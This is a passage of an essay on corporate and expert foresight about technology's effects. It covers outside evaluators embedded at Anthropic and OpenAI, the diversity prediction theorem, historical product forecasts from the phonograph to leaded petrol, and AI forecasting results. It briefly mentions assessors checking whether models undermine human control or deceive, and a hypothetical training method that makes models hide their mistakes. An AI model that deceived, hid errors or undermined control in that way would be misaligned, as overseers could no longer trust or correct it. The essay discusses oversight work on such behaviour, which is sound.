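In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives METR "employee-like access" and has METR report its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), it cannot veto their published conclusions.

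OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. The assessors' own announcements, and the extracts collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), show that the terms vary a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the most detail.

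| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months; they can publish what staff tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently |
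| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures OpenAI's own tests may have missed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no publishing of results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models as they train | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

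This is much more than outsiders had before, but at OpenAI it is less than an employee has. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Hayek's point applies inside a company too, since an engineer who notices something odd may never put it in a document. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

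Even when a company gives outside evaluators deep access, the public may not learn much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say that the redactions affected the evidence for them. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to read it. METR probably learned much more of what Anthropic knew than the public did.

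OpenAI's first assessments also concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They let outsiders see more of what the company sees, which is the right remedy when the company knows the most. They don't help in cases like the tired nurse or the letting agent's software, where other people know more than the company.

### What an average can and cannot correct

Suppose that the company, its assessors and its users did all share what they know. The simplest way to combine their views is to ask each for a number and take the average. Scott Page, who studies complex systems, explained when this helps with a result he called the diversity prediction theorem, in *The Difference* (2007). The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance:

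(c − T)² = average of (sᵢ − T)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

T is the true value, each sᵢ is one person's forecast and c is the average forecast. The proof is to write each person's error, sᵢ − T, as (sᵢ − c) + (c − T), then square it and average over everyone. The cross term disappears because the forecasts' differences from their average add up to zero.

Suppose a new product will cause 100 serious incidents in a year, and three people forecast 40, 60 and 80. Their squared errors are 3,600, 1,600 and 400, which average about 1,867. The average forecast is 60, so the variance of the forecasts is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3, or about 267. The crowd's squared error is 1,867 − 267 = 1,600, which corresponds to an error of 40 incidents.

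The crowd does better than its members do on average, as the theorem guarantees whenever they disagree. But it does no better than the person who said 60, and worse than the one who said 80. Everyone guessed too low, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Adding a thousand people with the same mix of opinions would still give an average of 60.

Adding a different sort of person might help. If a fourth forecaster says 140, the average rises to 80 and the crowd's error falls from 40 to 20. The new forecaster is off by 40, as much as the person who said 60, but in the other direction. More disagreement doesn't always reduce the crowd's error, though. If the fourth forecast had been 0, the variance would have more than tripled, from 267 to 875, but the average would have fallen to 45 and the crowd's error would have grown to 55. Because the theorem is algebra, it holds for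 any forecasts, however bad, and it can't be used to choose in advance which forecaster to add.

### Adding outcomes to the list

Averaging forecasts cannot add an outcome that no forecaster listed. If ten people divide all their probability among the same five possible harms, each has in effect given a sixth harm zero probability, so the average is also zero.

Averaging can even make a company overlook a harm that one person has listed. Suppose the nurse puts the chance of mistakes with the new pumps at 30%, and nine engineers who have never seen the pumps put it at 0%. The average is 3%. If the company investigates only harms above 5%, it will drop the one its best-informed participant was worried about. So it makes sense to combine everyone's lists first and ask for probabilities only after people have explained their entries.

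Combining participants' lists of possible harms can quickly produce a longer list. If each participant has a 10% chance of thinking of a particular harm, and they think independently, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With thirty participants it is about 96%. The group can do well even if no member is particularly good at thinking of harms, which is why wider participation can add more to foresight than averaging can.

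Who takes part matters more than how many people do. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard that requires organisations to identify the groups an AI system affects, directly or indirectly. For autonomous vehicles, it lists parking enforcers, taxi unions and disability advocates as well as drivers. A blind pedestrian may well ask how to hear an electric car coming, a question that might not occur to engineers. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for systematically involving affected people remain limited or little used, despite evidence that involving them helps frame problems more fairly and with more sensitivity to context.

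More participants also raise more false alarms, which someone has to sort through. A long list of risks can mislead by looking complete. Companies use published catalogues of AI risks to reduce blind spots, but Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that companies may mistake these catalogues for the whole range of dangers.

### Why many observers can miss the same thing

The figure of 96% depends on people thinking independently, and often they don't. Suppose that half of all harms lie outside what everyone in the group learned to look for, and that each participant has a 20% chance of thinking of any harm in the other half. Each still finds 10% of harms on average, as before. But ten participants together now find only about 45%, and thirty find just under 50%, which is the limit for any number of people of the same kind.

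Shared training can produce this pattern, because people who studied the same subjects, read the same papers and moved between the same few organisations will tend to worry about the same things. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. The charge that these ties will make METR go easy on Anthropic seems too strong, given how bluntly METR criticised the company's survey. The ties are a more persuasive reason to expect shared blind spots, since friends can argue fiercely over a sample size and still overlook the same risks.

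Companies can also narrow the search for dangers by choosing what outside assessors look for. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles in September 2026 that it wanted outside assessors to work to. A company has good reasons to say where it wants help, but its list of priorities will probably omit any danger it has overlooked. METR's terms at OpenAI partly address this by letting METR set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But METR works at both companies, so a gap in its methods could leave the same danger unnoticed at each.

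Observers with different backgrounds may still rely on the same sources. Many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that these may over-represent events that attracted publicity rather than the most likely or most severe ones. If an insurer, a regulator and a university start from the same database, their agreement adds little to what the database contained. The same is true of ten teams that ask one language model to suggest possible harms, since their lists may well overlap.

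Commercial secrecy, by contrast, keeps people from learning what others already know. Suppose one developer discovers that a common training method makes models hide their mistakes, but doesn't tell anyone. A second developer may then use the method without knowing the danger. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a serious reason if faster development is itself dangerous. Some arrangements let a few more people see such findings without publishing them. Transluce, for example, will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can act on them at OpenAI, but a rival about to make the same mistake will not have seen them.

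## Historical cases of firms predicting the effects of their own products

Records from older industries help show how often companies miss something important about their own products. Inventors and manufacturers wrote down what their products were for, how many they would sell, and sometimes what harm the products might do. Historians have since compared many of these statements with what happened.

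### What people would do with the product

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877. The next year, in *The Phonograph and its Future*, published in the North American Review, he listed the uses he expected. He called letter-writing and other dictation its "main utility" and designed the machine with that in mind. He also wrote that people would "undoubtedly" use it for music, and imagined recording a friend's singing in the morning to entertain guests that evening, though he is often described as having missed the music industry. In *The Perfected Phonograph* (1888), he numbered the uses, with dictation first, music fourth and talking clocks seventh. By 1892 the North American Phonograph Company was advertising records of bands, banjos and piccolos in a trade journal, The Phonogram.

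Edison foresaw that the phonograph would be used for music, the use that mattered most, but ranked it too low. In 1878 he dismissed the machine's loss of tone as "a non-essential", which is fair for a business letter but not for a song, though he did expect to improve it. He also listed as an accomplishment that the phonograph could capture sounds "with or without the knowledge or consent of the source". This describes covert recording, but he did not discuss who might object. He also did not ask what would happen to professional musicians, even in 1888, when he was promising whole operas on cylinders at home. A theatre musician could have raised that question at once, so the effect on musicians is a consequence that a company could have found but did not look for.

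The telephone industry was wrong for longer about how people would use its product. According to Fischer (1990), *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, promoters assumed that people would use the telephone like its ancestor, the telegraph, and not for gossip, but customers chatted anyway. Smithsonian Magazine describes a telephone manager who surveyed calls in 1909 and disapprovingly classed 30% of them as "idle gossip", averaging 7.5 minutes each. By 1911, a Californian company was selling its service as a cure for farm wives' loneliness, but most of the industry did not promote sociable calls until the 1920s.

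Telephone companies could observe every day that customers used the telephone to chat, but they took this for misuse and failed to act on what they saw. Edison had already complained in his 1878 article, two years after Alexander Graham Bell's patent, that people used the telephone only for "chit-chat" and minor business, because it left no record. The companies also had a financial reason to object, since many customers paid a flat rate for local calls, and a long chat tied up the line without bringing in any money. Fischer puts more weight on habits of thought inherited from telegraphy.

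Engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, were developing the laser for communications while the labs' patent lawyers apparently failed to see that use. Three Bell Labs veterans recall in *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* (Nelson, Collins and Kaiser, 2010) that communication was the motive for the work from the start. In the usual story, which the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg retells in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the lawyers at first refused to apply for a patent because light had never mattered to communications. Rosenberg's source is Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, so there is probably some truth in it. But the engineers soon got their way, and AT&T had filed for the patent by August 1958, less than a year after Townes first wrote the idea in his notebook (Bromberg, 1988, *The Birth of the Laser*). The patent was titled "Masers and maser communications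 system" (Patent Yogi).

The engineers did not foresee that lasers would become important to telephone calls only in combination with optical fibre, which existed in the early 1960s but was not yet good enough. In 1960 they demonstrated the laser's promise by sending a beam 25 miles through open air. Rosenberg notes that an excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry did not discuss fibre at all. The first transatlantic fibre cable, in 1988, could carry 40,000 conversations, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966. Rosenberg argues more generally that the effect of one invention often depends on another that nobody has made yet.

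The laser's history fits the distinction between predicting a discovery's outline and predicting its details. In November 1957, before anyone had built a laser, a Columbia graduate student named Gordon Gould listed radar, communication and nuclear fusion among its possible uses. He did not list compact discs, which required cheap digital electronics as well as lasers and so were arguably harder to foresee in 1957 than anything the patent lawyers overlooked.

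### How many people would buy it

Business writers often cite a forecast that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual figure was about 109 million, or 121 times as many. They disagree about the forecast's source. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* attributes it to the consultancy McKinsey, working for AT&T in 1980, while IEEE-USA InSight dates McKinsey's study to 1983. *McCaw/AT&T History* attributes the number to projections that AT&T itself filed with the US communications regulator, and that the cable-television entrepreneur Craig McCaw found in 1981. If that date is right, the forecast can't have originated in 1983. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the newsletter So What?, describes it as a forecast for the whole world. The number is probably genuine, but its author and date are uncertain, and some of these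 accounts may be copying others.

Other forecasts from the period make it more believable. Motorola, which had developed a hand-held mobile phone in 1973, made projections in 1980 that Time reproduces. Leinster (1984) gave a shorter-range forecast in Fortune, and RCR Wireless describes a later one by industry analysts.

| Forecast made | By | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Motorola | 207,399 phones in ten large US markets in 2000 | 109 million users nationwide |
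| 1980–83 | AT&T or McKinsey | 900,000 US subscribers by 2000 | 109 million |
| 1984 | Fortune | Nearly 1 million by 1990 | 1 million by 1987 |
| 1993 | Industry analysts | Up to 25 million by 1997 | Over 60 million in 1998 |

All four forecasts were too low, so AT&T's underestimate was not unusual. An error of 121 times is also less extreme than it sounds, because small yearly errors in the same direction multiply. If the true growth factor is about a third larger than expected each year, the forecast will be 121 times too low after the 17 years from 1983 to 2000 (1.326¹⁷ ≈ 121).

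The forecasters also had a different product in mind. AT&T thought of cellular service as a better telephone for moving vehicles, according to IEEE's *Calling on the Road* (2025), and in the mid-1980s a car phone cost $2,500 and a portable one $4,000. The forecast of 900,000 may have been sensible for car phones at that price. Rosenberg makes the same defence of people who saw almost no market for computers in the 1940s, when a computer filled a large room and used 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes. They failed to foresee how much the machine would improve. Experts also underestimated the jet engine. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, but within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

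AT&T could have used a survey in 1980 to foresee the outline of a mass market for pocket phones. Tech Insider's *AT&T survey of demand for wireless communications* records that in 1991 the company asked more than a thousand people about such phones, and estimated that over half of American households would want some such service once it had been widely available for ten years. In 1980, people who had never seen a pocket phone might have given useless answers, and nobody could promise that prices would fall, but a similar survey was possible. Few people at AT&T seem to have cared, which also mattered. A former insider recalls in RCR Wireless' *Breaking Ma Bell* that "No one thought there was any future in this cellular stuff," and when the company broke up in 1984, its cellular licences went to the new regional companies.

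### Harms to other people

AT&T bore much of the cost of its mistake. But when a company misjudges a harm, other people usually suffer most of it, so the company has less reason to find out early. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, led the work on two of the best-known examples, leaded petrol in the early 1920s and CFC refrigerants at the end of that decade.

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Midgley's team wanted a gas that was neither toxic nor flammable, and in 1928 they found one, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC). Two years later he demonstrated it to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. He was right about both properties, but the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and the chlorine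 they release destroys ozone. Someone in 1930 might have asked where such a stable gas would end up, but nobody could have found out or predicted the damage to ozone. Sydney Chapman was only then publishing the first theory of how ozone forms, and no instrument could detect traces of CFCs in the air until decades later.

However, whether a harm is foreseeable can change over time. In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues reported finding a CFC in the air over the Atlantic and saw no conceivable hazard in it. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. In 1975 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. In 1988, the year after governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, it committed to phasing them out. The harm was therefore unforeseeable at launch,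 discoverable by the early 1970s and foreseen from 1974. Ignorance at launch can excuse a company's decision to launch a product, but not its later decisions to keep selling it.

The danger of leaded petrol was easier to foresee, because people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. It went on sale in 1923, the year its inventor, Thomas Midgley, took time off to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens more fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive. David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz describe the public row that followed in *A "Gift of God"?* (1985). Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned in 1925 that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed, a problem later known as the Collingridge dilemma.

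A government committee examined 252 people, including drivers and garage workers, after at most a few years of exposure to leaded gasoline. In 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, but said that longer experience might show otherwise and asked for more research. For decades afterwards, most of that research came from scientists paid by the industry. The companies had heard the warning but went ahead, and they failed to look for some of the harms it covered, since the evidence that small doses of lead damage children's intelligence came mainly from the 1970s onwards.

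Exxon tried to predict how its products would affect the climate. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compares later measurements with every available projection of global temperature that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and scientific papers. It compares warming over time, and also warming relative to the actual build-up of the factors that drive it, so that a wrong guess about future emissions would not count against a good climate model.

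Depending on the test, 63% to 83% of Exxon's projections were accurate. On average they implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Supran and his co-authors also calculated a "skill score", on which 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming that the temperature will not change. If the world warms by 0.20°C in a decade, a projection of 0.25°C scores 75%. Exxon's average score was between 67% and 75%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

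Yet in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, was still dismissing such projections as the product of unproven models or sheer speculation. ExxonMobil denies that it knew one thing and said another. Some of the projections came from outside researchers rather than the company's own models, and its scientists published much of their work in journals that anyone could read. Publication is a partial defence against the charge of secrecy, but it makes the case more troubling for humanity as a whole, because society had the forecast too, both from Exxon's papers and from academic and government projections that were about as good.

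### What the famous mistakes leave out

It is hard to generalise from stories like these. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy noticed that authors who think long-range forecasting is feasible list a few forecasts that look prescient, while authors who disagree list a few bad failures. Rosenberg calls his own evidence "anecdotal" and says he deliberately included many of the twentieth century's most important innovations. That makes underestimates look more common than they are, because technologies that failed don't get onto such a list. Suppose a forecaster predicts that none of 1,000 new products will ever amount to much. If ten become enormous, the forecaster is right 990 times, but only the ten mistakes end up in collections of bad predictions.

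This forecaster's rule has some support. Rosenberg himself says that the vast majority of attempts to innovate fail, and *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees with the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, with exceptions such as wireless telephony. But it is a poor rule for predicting harms, because being wrong ten times in a thousand could be disastrous.

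Some famous bad predictions may never have been made. Lists such as *Calibrated Forecasts* quote Thomas Watson of IBM as saying in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers", but nobody has found a source from the time. IBM attributes the quotation to a garbled remark by his son, Thomas Watson Jr., at a shareholders' meeting in 1953. He said that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine on a sales tour and had come back with eighteen. If so, the original remark was about a machine selling better than expected over a few weeks, not about the long-term market for computers. Rosenberg does report that Watson senior rejected the idea of a large market, so the quotation may not misrepresent him badly, but it adds no evidence about what he thought.

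Some stories about the telephone are also unverified. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* repeats, without vouching for it, a story that the president of Western Union called the telephone an "electrical toy" when he had the chance to buy the rights. Vangard Sciences circulated a supposed Western Union committee report in the 1980s with the note "Origin unknown, but very plausible". American Heritage also attributes to Edison the remark that the phonograph was "not of any commercial value". He may have said so at a low point, but in 1878 he expected businesses as far away as Hong Kong to use it.

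Hindsight also distorts how we judge warnings. Henderson's looks unmistakable now because lead caused the harm he feared, and nobody republishes the warnings of 1925 that came to nothing. Whether a warning counts as a false alarm can also depend on when one checks. In 1961 a Detroit newspaper put "death ray" at the top of its list of the laser's uses. Bell Labs had coached its scientists to deflect such questions, and Nelson and colleagues attributed such talk to science-fiction fantasies and Cold War fears. But by 1996 the New York Times was describing a laboratory's lasers as powerful enough to shoot down missiles. Dated documents, such as Facebook's 2012 prospectus, at least record what a company said beforehand.

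Anecdotes favor failed predictions, so a fairer test is to collect the forecasts about one technology, good and bad, and compare them all with what happened. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, did this for the telephone in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), which covers 1876 to the Second World War. The people who built the telephone system predicted its effects rather well. In March 1878 Bell wrote to investors describing wires that would join homes, shops and factories through a central office, and later join one city to another. An article by Edison that year described a subscriber in New York asking for a three-minute private connection to one in Boston. Both predictions came true. Many of the worst forecasts, including that the telephone would defeat crime, came from journalists and reformers. Pool credited the better ones to people who understood both the technology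 and what customers would pay for.

Pool's sample is limited because it covers a single technology, and one that succeeded. He found remarkably few serious forecasts or analyses of the telephone's effects on society. The builders were good at predicting the network itself, which was partly under their control, but most of them said little about how it would affect friendship or the layout of cities. The effects were hard to establish even afterwards, and Pool wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction," in a passage that American Heritage quotes.

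### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like telephone users, many chatbot users want conversation as well as help with work, and a developer that regards one of these as the real use may misread its own records, as the telephone companies did. The computer is an even closer parallel. As late as 1956, the computing pioneer Howard Aiken said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations had the same basic logic as one for making out a department store's bills. The logic did turn out to be the same, so any list of uses drawn up by the machine's designers was bound to be incomplete. Language models are more general still, and an item such as "answering questions" is too broad to help a company decide what to test.

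The most obvious difference between AI and these earlier products is how fast it has spread. In 1929, 53 years after Bell's patent, 42% of American households had a telephone. Rosenberg dates the electric age from the early 1880s, yet only a quarter of American factories used electric power in 1910, and three-quarters did twenty years later. Conversational AI gained a billion weekly users within four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, largely because people already had the phones and internet connections it needed. Some of its effects will therefore show up much sooner than those of lead did. But if a company waits for the evidence, hundreds of millions of people may already be relying on the product by the time it arrives.

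Developers can also see and change more than the older firms could. A telephone manager had to run a special survey to learn why people were calling, whereas an AI company keeps records of conversations. Within a day, it can alter or withdraw a model it hosts, while DuPont could not remove CFCs that had reached the stratosphere. A company loses this control once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can keep a copy.

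Exxon's success at forecasting would be the hardest for an AI company to repeat. Exxon's scientists forecast one physical quantity, using equations that outsiders could check, and the atmosphere does not react to forecasts. No comparable equations connect a language model to loneliness or unemployment, so an AI company could not expect to match Exxon's accuracy on such questions by hiring equally good scientists. It could still publicly cast doubt on its own forecasts, as Exxon did.

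## Forecasts checked against what happened

Pool could find few serious forecasts of the telephone's effects on society. A stricter test of foresight is to take a list of forecasts written in advance and score them all by the same rule, including the embarrassing ones. Researchers have done this for technology in general and, more recently, for AI.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of technologists and futurists to rate the forecasts. The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener should have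 got 80 or more right.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) later reviewed the book and thought Albright's scoring method reasonable. Futurists who grade their own predictions tend to get better results. Hinesight, the blog of the futurist Andy Hines, reports a success rate of about 67% for Hines and his colleagues, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% were wrong. They may have been better forecasters, but people who grade themselves also decide which predictions are close enough to count as correct.

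Kahn and Wiener did much better in one field, computers and communication. About 80% of their forecasts there were correct, which is roughly what "very likely" should mean. Albright attributed this to a sustained trend in computing. As costs fell, more people could experiment with computers, and their work kept the trend going. He advised forecasters to look for other such trends.

In other fields they expected too much. The economist John Kay points out that nobody lights cities with artificial moons or lives in undersea colonies. Automated grocery stores were technically feasible, but people didn't want them. So the computing result gives us much more reason to trust forecasts of AI's capabilities than forecasts of how people will use it.

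A larger study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), evaluated several hundred forecasts and compared nine of their attributes. Only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods beat qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related study that one of the same researchers wrote for the US Defense Department in 2012, in which quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than expert opinion did.

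Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so adding a few years to a forecast is not a reliable way to correct it. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, though the researchers could not tell why from the data. Forecasts in government documents had similar success rates to others, but the researchers had to interpret them more before scoring them.

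### The 2022 tournament

The best set of scored forecasts about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The institute put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that could be settled by 2025.

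Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
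| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

These four errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will be wrong about all four outcomes. The superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500, only if the outcomes were independent.

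The same people who expected too little of AI were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply conservative about technology in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts had been 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

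Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median member of the public would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile among the participants. Foresight on such questions is therefore better than guessing. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this to the fact that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

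The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, in line with the diversity prediction theorem. Weak evidence suggests that the median also beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, so the scores support neither pessimism nor optimism about AI.

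The next large set of questions can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others concern the labour force in rich countries and software's share of the US economy. To get information sooner, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) recruited a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and questions them roughly once a month. Unlike a single survey, this should show whether experts change their minds before an event or only after it. The panel's longer-range forecasts, like those from the tournament, cannot yet be checked.

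### When the trend changes

Following the trend worked well in the tournament, but it fails when the trend changes, as it did for OpenAI's models in 2026. In November the company published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a part of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that actually came next. A lower number means better prediction.

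Standard scaling laws say that the loss L falls as computing power C grows, roughly according to

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is a floor that no amount of computing power can get below, and A and α are positive constants. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. Suppose the distance is 1 and it shrinks by 10% a year. The loss falls by 0.1 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.081 in the third, so progress should gradually slow down.

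OpenAI's loss did the opposite. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the probability that a model typically gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Someone who extended the old line from February to November would have expected the loss to fall by 0.017, but on the new line it fell by 0.117.

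Whether anyone should have foreseen this depends on the cause. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that METR overlooked the most ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research took effect at once. The commenter does not claim to have proved this. If it is right, the fast rate should end when OpenAI has used up its backlog, and OpenAI's staff could have expected a jump that outsiders, who saw only a smooth line, could not. One cannot determine from Cotra and Denain's straight lines whether this explanation is right or the acceleration is lasting.

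It is also unclear how well a fall in loss predicts what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

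Two indices of overall capability did not show the break seen in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered a hypothesis in December that might explain the difference, which is that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem.

Measured AI capabilities have also departed from their earlier trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while the pace on the fourth did not change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* adds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. An analyst who extrapolated Anthropic's trend in early 2025 might have had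 good data and a sensible method and still been wrong within a year.

As with the forecasts of mobile phones, a wrong growth rate quickly produces a large error. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in about half of its attempts. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5. Over two years, the time horizon would multiply by about 11 at the old rate and about 116 at the new one, so a forecast made with the old rate would be too low by a factor of nearly 11.

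*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusual because it combines a story about society with checkable numbers. In it, AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and soon produce systems far beyond human ability. In February 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025. It found that the quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on course. At that pace, a milestone that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years.

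The project graded itself, so the grade calls for the same caution as the futurists' scores, although the project did report that it had been too fast. The grade also covers only the scenario's first, least dramatic months. The scenario's most important claims concern what happens after AI starts to speed up AI research, and a good or bad score for 2025 is weak evidence about those. Thomas Kwa's entry in METR's *Notes* shows how much such a forecast depends on the model behind it. Kwa used a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, with eight parameters, and got a date of about 2032 for 99% automation of AI research, which also can't be scored yet.

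### What the British government expected in 2023

Most of these forecasters answered questions that someone else had set, but a government has to work out for itself what to worry about. The British government tried to do this in a set of papers it published in October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes the papers as three parts of one report.

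The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 50 experts before writing *Future risks of frontier AI*, which looks ahead to 2030 and includes five short scenarios. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* drew partly on intelligence assessments. It gives numerical ranges for its verbal probabilities, which makes its forecasts easier to score. For example, "unlikely" means 25–35% and "highly unlikely" means 10–20%.

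Here is how some of the main expectations in the two papers compare with events up to late 2026:

| Subject | Expectation in October 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies | A select few, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta | **Mostly right.** The first three still lead |
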